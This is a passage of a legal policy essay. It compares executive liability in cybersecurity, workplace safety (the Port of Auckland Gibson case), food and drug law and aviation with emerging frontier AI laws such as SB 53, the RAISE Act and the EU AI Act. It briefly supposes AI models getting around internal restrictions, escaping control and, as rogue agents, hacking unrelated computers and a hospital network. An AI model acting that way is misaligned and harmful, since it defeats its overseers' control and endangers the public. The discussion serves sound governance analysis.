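Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company over a 2014 data breach. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the agency about Uber's security. Ten days later, hackers emailed him saying they had found a way in. They had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers. Sullivan's team paid them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC. When a new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan gave a misleading account.

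In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. On appeal, he argued among other things that the agreements had made the hackers' access authorised after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and upheld both convictions in March 2025.

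The case frightened many security chiefs, but prosecutors charged Sullivan over concealing the breach, not over running poor security. His guilt did not depend on how good his security was, so a due diligence defence would have had no bearing on either charge.

Timothy Brown's case was closer to ordinary security work. He led information security at SolarWinds, which had a statement on its website describing strong password rules and limits on who could use sensitive systems. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and the company for fraud. The SEC alleged that he had promoted the statement while he and his colleagues were describing serious weaknesses internally. In one presentation, he had said that the company's critical assets were in a very vulnerable state.

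In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He rejected the SEC's theory that poor cybersecurity controls broke a law on internal accounting controls, and he dismissed the claims over how SolarWinds had described the attack after discovering it. He let the fraud claim over the website statement go ahead against the company and Brown. In November 2025, before any trial, the SEC dropped the case permanently, saying that its decision to do so did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the statement was fraudulent, so the case doesn't show that Brown did wrong or that security chiefs are safe from such claims.

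Of the three cases, only the one involving Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, saw an agency pursue an executive for weak security itself. In 2018 the company gave an executive access to its code storage for a one-day event and never revoked it. Two years later a hacker got in with a password the executive had reused, found login details for Drizly's databases and copied data on about 2.5 million customers. Drizly had a warning in 2018, when an employee exposed similar login details and strangers used its servers to mine cryptocurrency.

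The FTC named Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, as well as the company. It alleged that he had hired senior people for finance, law, marketing and other functions but nobody senior for security. He and Drizly settled, and the order became final in January 2023. Rellas paid no fine, but the order also applies to his future jobs. If he becomes the chief executive or majority owner of a business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, or a senior officer responsible for its security, he has to make sure it has a security programme.

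One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected to naming Rellas. She thought that a chief executive has to choose which problems need personal attention, and that the agency was second-guessing that choice. Two of her colleagues answered that running a big company does not excuse putting legal duties below other priorities. The 2018 incident weakens Wilson's objection, because a careful chief executive would at least have asked afterwards who was responsible for preventing another. Rellas settled, so no court tested these arguments.

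### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who is liable | For what | Defence | Documents that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Act (not in force in June 2026) | Directors and officers who took part in the company's breach or let it pass | Breaching the duties to run a programme, report incidents and keep records | Due diligence, which the executive must prove | Records of steps taken under the programme |
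| NIS2 as applied in Germany | Managers, to their own company | Losses from a culpable failure to implement or monitor security measures | In a stock corporation, managers prove that they took prudent care | Monitoring reports, decisions and training certificates |
| New York's rule | Mainly the company, on two executives' signatures | Breaking the rule or certifying wrongly | None, but good faith can reduce the penalty | The certificate and five years of supporting records |
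| Crimes in Sullivan's case | The individual | Obstructing an investigation and concealing a felony | He lacked the required knowledge or intent | Messages, payment records and the false agreements |
| Fraud claim in Brown's case | The company and the individual | Misleading investors | The statement was accurate, or he was not even reckless about its truth | The public statement and internal assessments |
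| FTC order in the Drizly case | The company and its chief executive | Unreasonable security and misleading promises about it | Untested, because they settled | Evidence of earlier warnings and of who was responsible for security |

The Sullivan and Brown cases rested mainly on what the executives themselves had said. A court could compare what each executive told outsiders with what he knew, so neither case required an agreed standard of good security. The Drizly case did require some such standard, and the FTC could point to precautions that were cheap and familiar by 2020.

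### What carries over to AI deployment

The duty to approve carries over well to frontier AI. A board could approve the developer's safety framework, which sets out how the company tests its models and which safeguards each level of danger requires. A named officer could approve each deployment under that framework. Cybersecurity law mostly requires managers to approve a continuing programme, but releasing a model is a single decision and often the last good chance to stop. Internal use needs the same approval, since a model can cause harm from inside the company before any customer has access to it.

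An AI law should not copy the Canadian wording unchanged. If executives are liable only when they went along with a breach, they have a reason to stay out of discussions about deployment. If the law instead names the officer who must approve a deployment and makes it an offence to deploy without that approval, the officer can't escape liability by not having seen the test results.

Training is useful too, but Germany's three-year interval is far too long. Developers release new models several times a year, and an officer who learned about safety testing three years ago may not understand the current results. She should get a briefing whenever a model can do something dangerous that its predecessors could not. The people who ran the tests should give the briefing, and the record should include her questions.

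Certification may be the most valuable requirement to borrow, provided that executives certify facts. Nobody can honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, but an officer can certify that staff ran the tests in the safety framework on the version the company is about to deploy, that she has read the results, and that a list of failed tests and unresolved objections is complete. If she signs knowing that staff skipped a test, a court can find the statement false without deciding how much testing is enough. New York's alternative form, which lets an executive admit a gap, is also worth copying because it gives her less reason to hide one. But an admission should not by itself permit the deployment. A bank that lacks some access controls can usually keep operating while it adds them, whereas a developer can hold a model back until it has finished testing whether the model could help someone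 build biological weapons.

A fixed list of technical controls is harder to apply to frontier AI. Multi-factor authentication is either on or off, it works in much the same way at every bank, and security specialists broadly agree that leaving it off is careless. The safeguards that stop a model from helping an attacker have no comparable record. Someone may find a way around them the week after release, and a test that finds no dangerous ability may have missed one. If a legislature wrote today's tests into a statute, a court could convict an executive who replaced an outdated test with a better one and acquit another who ran only the outdated test.

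Some of a developer's work is ordinary cybersecurity, though, and the list does apply to that work. Limiting who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and keeping a test environment off the internet are both access control problems. An executive who neglects them has no better excuse than Drizly had. For newer safeguards, a compromise could follow New York's treatment of alternatives. The safety framework would name a default test or control, and an officer could approve a replacement if she explains in writing why it is at least as good and sets a date to review it.

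Cybersecurity law also assumes that the service will continue. A pipeline operator has to keep fuel moving while criminals try to break in, so a court judging its executives would ask what they could reasonably have done while the pipeline kept running. An executive deciding whether to deploy a new model can usually wait, and a court should treat delay as one of the reasonable steps she could have taken.

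## What safety-critical industries require, and the Port of Auckland case

Canada's cybersecurity law makes directors and officers liable if they took part in their company's violation of the law or went along with it. New Zealand's workplace safety law used almost the same wording until the country abandoned it after 29 men died in a coal mine. Directors and chief executives in New Zealand now have a positive duty to exercise due diligence, and prosecutors must prove any breach. In 2024 a judge convicted Anthony Gibson, the former chief executive of the Port of Auckland, of breaching that duty. Gibson cared about safety and had a specialist department working on it, as the head of a frontier AI developer probably would.

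### From Pike River to a duty on officers

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River mine on New Zealand's South Island. A royal commission found that the company had not heeded 21 reports of methane at explosive levels in the 48 days before the explosion. The board had not made sure that managers had the danger under control.

The law at the time held an officer guilty of a company's offence only if she had "directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in, or participated in" it. Justice Gault (2026) recounts in *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* that the commission thought this rule inadequate for making the people who govern a company play their part in managing safety. A director who never asked about methane could say that she had not acquiesced in the offence. A government taskforce recommended copying Australia's model safety laws, which had recently put a duty on officers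 themselves, and Parliament did so in the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015.

The Act counts directors as officers, along with anyone who has significant influence over the management of the business, such as a chief executive. An officer must use the care, diligence and skill that a reasonable officer would use in the same circumstances, given the nature of the business and her own position and responsibilities. That includes taking reasonable steps to:

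1. keep her knowledge of workplace health and safety up to date;
2. understand what the company does and the hazards that come with it;
3. ensure that the company has, and uses, appropriate resources and processes to eliminate or minimise risks;
4. ensure that it has processes for receiving information about incidents, hazards and risks, and for responding in time;
5. ensure that it has, and carries out, processes for meeting its legal duties;
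6. verify that the resources and processes in steps 3 to 5 exist and that people use them.

A mine director, for example, would learn how other mines control methane and find out how much gas her own seam releases. She would make sure that the mine had enough fans and sensors, that high readings reached someone who could stop work, and that the company followed the mining regulations. Then she would have someone check that the sensors worked and that miners left when an alarm sounded.

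The last step resembles the second half of Justice Dickson's test in *Sault Ste. Marie*, which is to make sure that the system works. But a New Zealand prosecutor does not have to wait for an injury, because the main offence is a breach of duty that exposes someone to a risk of death or serious harm. A court can convict an officer even if it does not convict the company. Most of Australia has materially the same duty, according to the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Officer due diligence duty*, so Australian courts are likely to find the Gibson judgment persuasive, though it does not bind them.

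### A death on the night shift

The Port of Auckland employed about 650 people in 2020 and handled at least 700,000 containers a year. Gibson had run it since 2011. The port had a ten-person safety team, external auditors and a database called PortSafe, where staff recorded incidents and safety checks. It had identified seven critical risks, including handling loads. To control that risk, one rule banned anyone from coming within three container widths, about 7.3 metres, of a working crane.

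Pala'amo Kalati, 31, was a lasher, securing containers to the ship and to one another with metal bars and locks. Early on 30 August 2020, he and another lasher asked their foreman whether they should secure some containers that the previous shift had released by mistake. The foreman let them, despite knowing the rule and knowing that a crane was unloading the neighbouring bays. The crane operator did not know the lashers were there and could not see them on his cameras. He lifted two containers together, but one lock was still fastened, so a third container came up with them by one corner. It broke loose and crushed Kalati.

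The port pleaded guilty, admitting that it had failed to document adequate exclusion zones around its cranes, to train workers properly and to supervise them closely enough to stop unsafe habits from developing. Maritime New Zealand, the regulator that brought the case, also prosecuted Gibson. It alleged that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the port had clear and effective exclusion zones or a proper process for coordinating lashers with crane operators, or to verify that such measures were in place and in use.

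### What Gibson should have found out

The trial lasted seven weeks and produced more than 2,400 pages of testimony. Judge Bonnar, who sat without a jury, asked what a careful, diligent and skilful officer would have done in Gibson's circumstances and whether Gibson had failed to do it. The port's guilt did not establish Gibson's, because a company can break the law even when an officer has done everything he reasonably could. Bonnar called the offence one of strict liability because the prosecution did not have to prove intent or recklessness. But unlike under Canadian strict liability, the prosecution did have to prove the lack of care beyond reasonable doubt.

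Lashers on the night shift often cut corners and ignored the three-container rule. The port's training assessment forms mentioned the rule but its training manuals did not, and workers disagreed about what it meant. Supervisors checked on the lashers at least once a shift and entered the results in PortSafe, but Gibson did not learn from the database or his managers that lashers were breaking the rule, and Gault accepted that Gibson didn't know.

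Gibson did, however, have reasons to doubt that his information was complete. In 2018 the driver of a straddle carrier, a vehicle that moves containers around the port, died at work. From then on, if not earlier, Gibson was on notice that the port had trouble monitoring "work as done", meaning what workers actually do rather than what the manuals tell them to do. A KPMG audit that year recommended better monthly safety reports. In March 2019 a report to the board on handling loads included a table of incidents and near misses, with a warning that the table was probably inaccurate because staff under-reported.

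In April or May 2019 the port's manager of stevedoring, three levels below Gibson, proposed organising the workforce into crews, each with a leader who could watch the work day and night. The plan might have helped, but his superiors rejected it without telling Gibson. He ran a small trial later that year, with Gibson's full support, and proposed the plan again in mid-2020. The proposal failed again, and this time Bonnar concluded that Gibson must have heard about it. In July 2020 the manager sent performance coaches to observe the night shift, but the observations stopped too. Gault thought Gibson should have known the work had stalled and should have asked why.

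Gibson tracked how many safety checks his staff carried out and set managers targets for them. In June 2020 he reported that staff had observed lashers 13 times by day and 8 times by night in the previous month. He also reported a new programme of random, unannounced night checks. But he needed to know how often lashers broke the rule, and his figures only counted checks, while the regular checks were missing the dangerous behaviour.

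Bonnar found two failures proved, over the exclusion zone and over verification. He acquitted Gibson of the third alleged failure, which concerned the port's decision during the COVID-19 pandemic to keep groups of workers apart by removing the person who directed lashers around the ship. The prosecution's expert could not say how New Zealand businesses generally managed such changes, so Bonnar could not be sure that Gibson had acted unreasonably. Under a due diligence defence, the same gap in the evidence would have counted against Gibson.

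The maximum fine for an officer was NZ$300,000. Bonnar fined Gibson NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 towards the cost of the prosecution. New Zealand law does not allow an executive to insure against such a fine.

### Gibson's objections on appeal

Gibson's lawyers argued that Bonnar had treated him as a proxy for the port. The regulator had not charged any directors or other managers, and none of his ten direct reports had testified. Gault agreed that a court must not attribute a company's failures to its chief executive, but he thought Bonnar had used the port's failures as background and then asked separately what Gibson should have done. The board's ultimate responsibility for safety did not excuse a chief executive who had overall responsibility at the executive level. This reasoning is legally sound, but it does not explain why the regulator charged only one person. The managers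 who blocked the crew plan arguably knew more about the night shift than Gibson did.

The lawyers also criticised the prosecution's main expert, an Australian accident investigator named Kahler, for relying on documents and interview statements. Kahler conceded that he would have spoken to people at every level if he had been advising the port. Gault replied that an expert witness may give an opinion on assumed facts, provided the judge decides whether the facts are true, and Bonnar's findings matched Kahler's assumptions. The defence's experts also had incomplete information.

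Gault was more sympathetic to the related complaint that nobody had shown what executives at comparable companies were doing. He thought Bonnar had been too quick to discount such evidence. Common practice can help a court decide what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless. Gibson lost even though defence witnesses said he was doing as much as any equivalent executive in New Zealand, or more.

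His broadest objection was that Bonnar had set the standard too high by expecting "systems leadership", a phrase that appears nowhere in the Act. Gault agreed that the law requires reasonable conduct rather than perfection. He broadly accepted that officers of large companies can delegate, need not micromanage and can rely on expert staff when that reliance is reasonable. But an officer can't assume, without proper enquiry, that the company's systems are working. For a known critical risk, a reasonable chief executive would have noticed the gaps in how the port managed its exclusion zones and done more to close them.

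He also thought the prosecution had given Gibson too little credit. Even Kahler described him as the kind of chief executive who would be at the terminal at 2 am if he thought there was a safety problem. Gibson once saw workers removing locks from containers hanging over the wharf, decided it was unsafe and started a worldwide search for a better method. The port ended up with special platforms, which one of its coaches called "one of the best things" it ever did for safety. But Gault held that good conduct in most areas does not excuse an unreasonable omission in another.

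Bonnar had called the platforms a "double-edged sword", partly because they showed that Gibson knew about the danger of suspended containers. Gault did not think they revealed a flaw in the port's systems, but he too relied on Gibson's awareness of the danger. Relying on that awareness comes close to punishing an executive for paying attention. Gault tried to prevent that by saying a hands-on chief executive must not face a higher standard than a remote one with the same responsibilities. The rule can prevent it only if courts ask what the remote executive should have known, as the Act allows.

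Courts judging an accident also have to guard against hindsight, as Gault said. Most of his reasons hold up, because the warnings about poor monitoring came before Kalati's death. When considering the fine, he also noted that the port had introduced further physical safety measures soon after the accident, and he took this to show that they had been readily available. That reason is weaker, because after a death companies find money and attention that they might reasonably have spent elsewhere before it.

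Gault dismissed the whole appeal in March 2026, although he put Gibson's culpability slightly lower than Bonnar had. He accepted that Gibson was not wilfully blind, but Gibson had failed to apply the lesson of the driver's death to the lashers working at night. In Delaware, Gibson would probably have escaped liability, since he tried in good faith to oversee safety and did not know that he was falling short.

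### How the burden of proof changed the Australian cases

The two sides also argued over Australian precedents. New South Wales used to hold directors liable for a company's safety offence unless they proved they had used "all due diligence" to prevent it. Bonnar had considered three cases under that law, and the defence failed in all three. In two recent cases under the newer positive duty, *Doble* in New South Wales and *Guilfoyle* in Queensland, courts acquitted executives who had relied on a manager responsible for safety.

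Gault found the older cases of limited help because the burden of proof and the wording were different. In one of them, the court had said that "all due diligence" means more than "due diligence". The results of the five cases are what one would expect if the burden mattered, but five cases with different facts can't show how much it matters. A legislature that copies "all due diligence" from Canada's cybersecurity law into an AI law may create a stricter test than it intended.

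### New Zealand's reform of the duty

Neither the court's summary, *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (Courts of New Zealand, 2026), nor the regulator's statement, *High Court dismisses Tony Gibson appeal* (Maritime NZ, 2026), mentions a further appeal. But Parliament has since changed the duty. The law firm Bell Gully's *Refocusing health and safety* noted calls after the conviction for a clearer limit on what officers must do. The workplace safety minister, Brooke van Velden, wanted to reduce directors' fear and the risk that they would do more than the law required (*Health And Safety Governance And Management Change Coming*).

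The changes became law in July 2026, and most take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law*. An officer's duty will then cover only her governance role, not any operational job she also does. The explanatory note in New Zealand Parliament's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* named chief executives among the officers whose duties had been unclear. The bill also turned the six steps from a list of examples into a complete definition of due diligence. Anderson Lloyd's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Act 2026* describes the final Act in similar terms.

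Both failures proved against Gibson would still fit the new definition. WorkSafe New Zealand, the regulator, says in *Understanding the changes to health and safety law* that officers must still verify that the business is using its resources and processes. In *Directors on notice*, James Warren (2026) concluded from the bill that the reform would not materially change the duty. That seems right for directors, but the reform may help chief executives. Gault refused to draw a clear line between governance and management because a chief executive's job includes both. The new Act does draw one, so the next chief executive in Gibson's position will argue that monitoring the night shift was a management task.

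The reform also creates a safe harbour, under which a person who follows an approved code of practice for a particular risk will count as having complied with the law on that risk. A 2024 code for loading and unloading ships already has approved status.

The reform may not last. Simpson Grierson reports that the opposition Labour Party has promised to repeal it. Kaitiaki's *You’ve got my commitment* (2026) reports that Winston Peters, the leader of the coalition party New Zealand First, made a similar promise to protesters in June. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that the November election left the coalition without a majority and dependent on a small centrist party.

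### The American rule for food and drugs

American food and drug law is harsher. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were adulterated or misbranded. A jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown he knew what was wrong with the drugs. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that Congress had chosen to put the risk on people who at least had the opportunity to inform themselves, rather than on a helpless public.

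Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The Court applied it again in *Park*, which concerned a rat-infested warehouse, and also recognised the defence of powerlessness. That defence is narrow. In 1976 a federal appeals court refused it to a Hawaiian food company and its president, whose warehouse let birds get at the rice. The materials they had ordered for a wire cage arrived late, but the court thought they could have built the cage sooner.

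The penalties can include prison. In 2010 eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company, caused a salmonella outbreak that may have sickened 56,000 people. The company's owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The government agreed it had found no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated, but the company's tests had repeatedly found salmonella in its barns. A judge sentenced each man to three months in prison. They argued that the constitution did not allow prison for an offence that required no guilty mind. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2016 by two votes to one, treating the sentences as punishment for the DeCosters' own failure to prevent the outbreak. One judge in the majority stressed that the men had been negligent.

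Under the American doctrine, a prosecutor would have had a much easier case against Gibson. She would have needed to show that the port broke the law and that he had the authority to prevent it. He could hardly have claimed to be powerless, and he might well have been convicted over the pandemic change too. But the trial would have given other executives little guidance, because the jury would not have had to decide what a reasonable chief executive would have done about the night shift.

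### Aviation's accountable executive

Aviation regulators settle in advance who is responsible for safety. The Federal Aviation Administration requires each airline to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations and controls the money and staff they need. The executive must sign the airline's safety policy, regularly review its safety performance and act when that performance is poor. She can delegate work but remains ultimately responsible for the safety of the airline's operations. In 2024 the agency extended these requirements to charter operators and the main aircraft manufacturers.

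The rule prevents a company from making an executive responsible for safety without giving her the money or authority to provide it. It would also have addressed part of Gibson's complaint, because everyone at the port would have known beforehand whose job it was to make sure the system worked. The rule does not by itself make the executive criminally liable when a plane crashes.

### What carries over to AI

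An AI developer might have a rule much like the Port of Auckland's exclusion rule, such as a requirement in its safety framework that staff test a model's hacking skills only on computers with no internet connection. An executive can't tell from reading the framework whether staff follow this rule, so she needs someone outside the testing team to try to reach the internet from those computers. A monthly count of completed tests would help her no more than Gibson's count of observations helped him.

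An executive also has to apply lessons from one part of the company to the others. If a coding model gets around a restriction inside the company and she fixes only that model, she has made Gibson's mistake. She should ask which other models work under similar restrictions and whether anyone has tested them.

Cranes and AI models differ most in how well people understand the danger. Everyone at the port knew that a falling container could kill, and keeping people away from the crane was an obvious precaution, so Gibson's main task was to enforce it. Developers often don't know what a new model can do until they test it, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen before. The steps about knowledge, hazards and incoming information therefore matter more for an AI executive than they did for Gibson. The executive should be able to show how she looked for unfamiliar dangers, as well as how she controlled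 the familiar ones.

This makes ignorance harder to judge. An executive might not know about a danger because no available test could have found it, or because she gave the testers three days when they needed three weeks. A due diligence defence should protect her in the first case but not the second. The American doctrine would treat both cases alike, since she could have prevented the harm by not releasing the model. Frankfurter's argument about the opportunity to inform oneself applies strongly to AI, because a developer knows far more about its model than the public does. But it justifies punishing an executive only if she didn't look properly for dangers.

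New Zealand's safe harbour is risky to copy for the same reason. A code for loading ships can stay useful for years, but a code for testing models could become outdated within months. An executive who followed it would still be legally protected, even if she knew it missed the most serious danger.

Industry practice will also be a weak guide to what is reasonable. A court judging a port can compare it with many others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they compete to release them quickly. If they all cut testing short, that should not make it reasonable for an executive to do the same.

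Two features of these laws are worth adopting almost unchanged. Each developer should name an accountable executive for deployment who controls the testing budget and can delay a release, which rules out a head of safety who can only advise. The offence should also cover creating a serious risk, as New Zealand's does, so that a regulator can act on a near miss. Waiting for harm is more dangerous with frontier models than with ports or egg farms, because there is no long history of accidents to learn from and the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

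## What AI law asks in 2026 and where personal liability could attach

The main laws on frontier AI have no equivalent of aviation's accountable executive. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all place their duties on the company that develops the model, and the company pays any penalty. A legislature could build on some of those duties to hold executives liable. One bill in Congress would let a court send an individual to prison.

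### One template in three states

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers release their models nationwide.

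All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They don't cover models trained with less computation, however dangerous those models are.

The laws cover catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This leaves a large gap, because if criminals direct a model step by step as it breaks into a hospital's computers, the attack probably falls outside this definition even if many patients die.

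California's duties are typical. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews the results before releasing the model or using it extensively internally. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. For internal use, the developer doesn't have to report publicly, but it must send a confidential summary to the state's emergency office, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about following their own framework.

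California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

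SB 53 does not require officers to sign anything and sets no penalties for them. But it does require companies to give employees who work on these risks a way to report dangers anonymously, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, withholding each report from anyone it accuses. Illinois has the same rule. An executive who receives such a report will struggle to claim later that she wasn't warned, though a quarterly report may arrive after the model it concerns has been released.

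New York leaves enforcement partly to its Department of Financial Services, which already makes two executives at each bank certify compliance with its cybersecurity rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not include that requirement. A large developer must file a statement listing its owners and three contacts, whose only role is to answer the government's questions. But the department decides the form of the statement and can demand further information in it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also notes the department's broad rulemaking power. The department could perhaps require an officer's signature without a new statute, although a personal penalty for a bad release would surely need one.

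Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report each year on whether the developer has substantially complied, and must assess whether it has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its framework. The lead auditor signs the report, so the one person who certifies compliance doesn't work for the developer. The audit could still matter a great deal to an executive. If the auditor reports that the head of safety can't delay a release, a chief executive who leaves things as they are has ignored a written warning.

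Illinois can also charge "any person", defined to include individuals, a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating a large frontier model without a filed disclosure statement or with a false one. The wording suggests that legislators had the developer in mind.

California came close to imposing personal liability on executives. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early version of the bill, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. The sponsor dropped the perjury penalty before the final vote, and the governor later vetoed the bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. The current laws therefore omit an officer's certificate that their drafters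 could have copied from SB 1047.

### Europe's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company that provides such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million.

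A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 (PPC Land, 2026) gives companies one way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it that year. The code's safety chapter comes closer to naming individuals than any of the state laws, because signatories must make members of senior management responsible for managing systemic risk and assign oversight to a board committee or similar body. But these responsibilities are internal to the company, and the Act gives the Commission no power to fine the managers who hold them.

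| Law | When it applies | Who certifies compliance | Maximum penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclosure and whistleblower rules from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 | The outside auditor | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
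| EU AI Act | Fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | No executive | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and technology executives announced an agreement on AI safety. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the companies would also develop robust internal controls. The others at the meeting included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

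The accord is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for breaking it, although Trump compared it to a constitution. Its test is also odd, because a system can work exactly as its designers intended and still be dangerous if they were careless about what they intended.

The accord could still affect an executive in court. If her company publicly promised independent audits and she released a model without one, a prosecutor would ask why she skipped a precaution her own company had endorsed. And if the company falsely announced that auditors had checked a model, it could break the state laws against false statements.

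### What the proposals would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, would create a federal version of the state laws. It would also cover non-public help with "cyber weapons", which would narrow the gap for attacks directed by humans. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether they were reducing catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the assessor's recommendations.

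Most of the bill's penalties fall on companies, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. But the commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order requiring a developer to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who willfully violated the order, or directed someone else to do so, could go to prison for up to ten years. A due diligence defence would add little for an executive accused of this, since someone who tried hard to obey the order did not willfully violate it.

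An executive might need a due diligence defence against the civil penalty for breaking an emergency order. The penalty runs to $10 million a day and applies even if the violation isn't willful. The order binds the developer and anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with the developer, which seems to include officers. Suppose the order tells a company to cut off all access to a model, and engineers miss one server. The officer who ran the shutdown could arguably owe the penalty even if she had ordered two separate checks. The bill has no exception for reasonable effort, and Congress should add one.

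The bill on hacking by AI agents, which Graham reported on 1 October, is narrower. Its sponsors are Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. Senators from both parties argued that civil and criminal liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Executives' exposure under any such law depends mainly on whether prosecutors must prove that a human intended the break-in. A law that requires this proof will rarely apply to an agent that went rogue, but without that requirement a careful executive will need a due diligence defence.

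Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty of care in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles a due diligence defence presented before anything goes wrong. It would let the government object before the model was released, and it would leave a dated record of the company's precautions that a court could later compare with what its executives did.

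By contrast, Illinois SB 3444 would have protected a developer from civil liability when a model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in damage, as long as the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. PPC Land reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. In April, when the bill was still in committee, its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. SB 315, which Illinois enacted in July, does not include this protection.

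The shield in SB 3444 slightly resembles a due diligence defence but protects much worse conduct. A developer that published a weak protocol and followed it carelessly would keep its protection, because carelessness falls short of recklessness. The lawyer Elena Gurevich wrote that the bill reduced liability to "compliance rituals". Under a proper due diligence defence, the developer would have to show that the protocol was adequate and that staff followed it.

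Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. It would make developers liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, with no defence of care. Canadian courts would call this absolute liability. The bill's stated reasons are that reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger and that victims cannot absorb losses on this scale.

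The model bill also defines a developer to include any person who controls one through day-to-day managerial authority over training or release, and it exempts board members who lack that authority. A chief executive who has it could therefore owe damages for a disaster even if she did everything possible to prevent it. The bill voids contracts that require outsiders to cover a developer's liability, but it would not stop the company from covering its chief executive's. Read literally, the same clause would void the developer's liability insurance, which is surely unintended.

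### Five offences a lawmaker could choose

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to two weeks of outside testing before every release. The officer who approves releases cuts the testing to four days to beat a competitor. A tester emails her that the model, working as an agent, sometimes breaks into computers unrelated to its task. She releases the model without replying and signs off a transparency report stating that the company followed its framework. A month later, the agent shuts down a hospital's network and patients die. A lawmaker could make any of five things here an offence, and a due diligence defence would serve a different purpose in each case.

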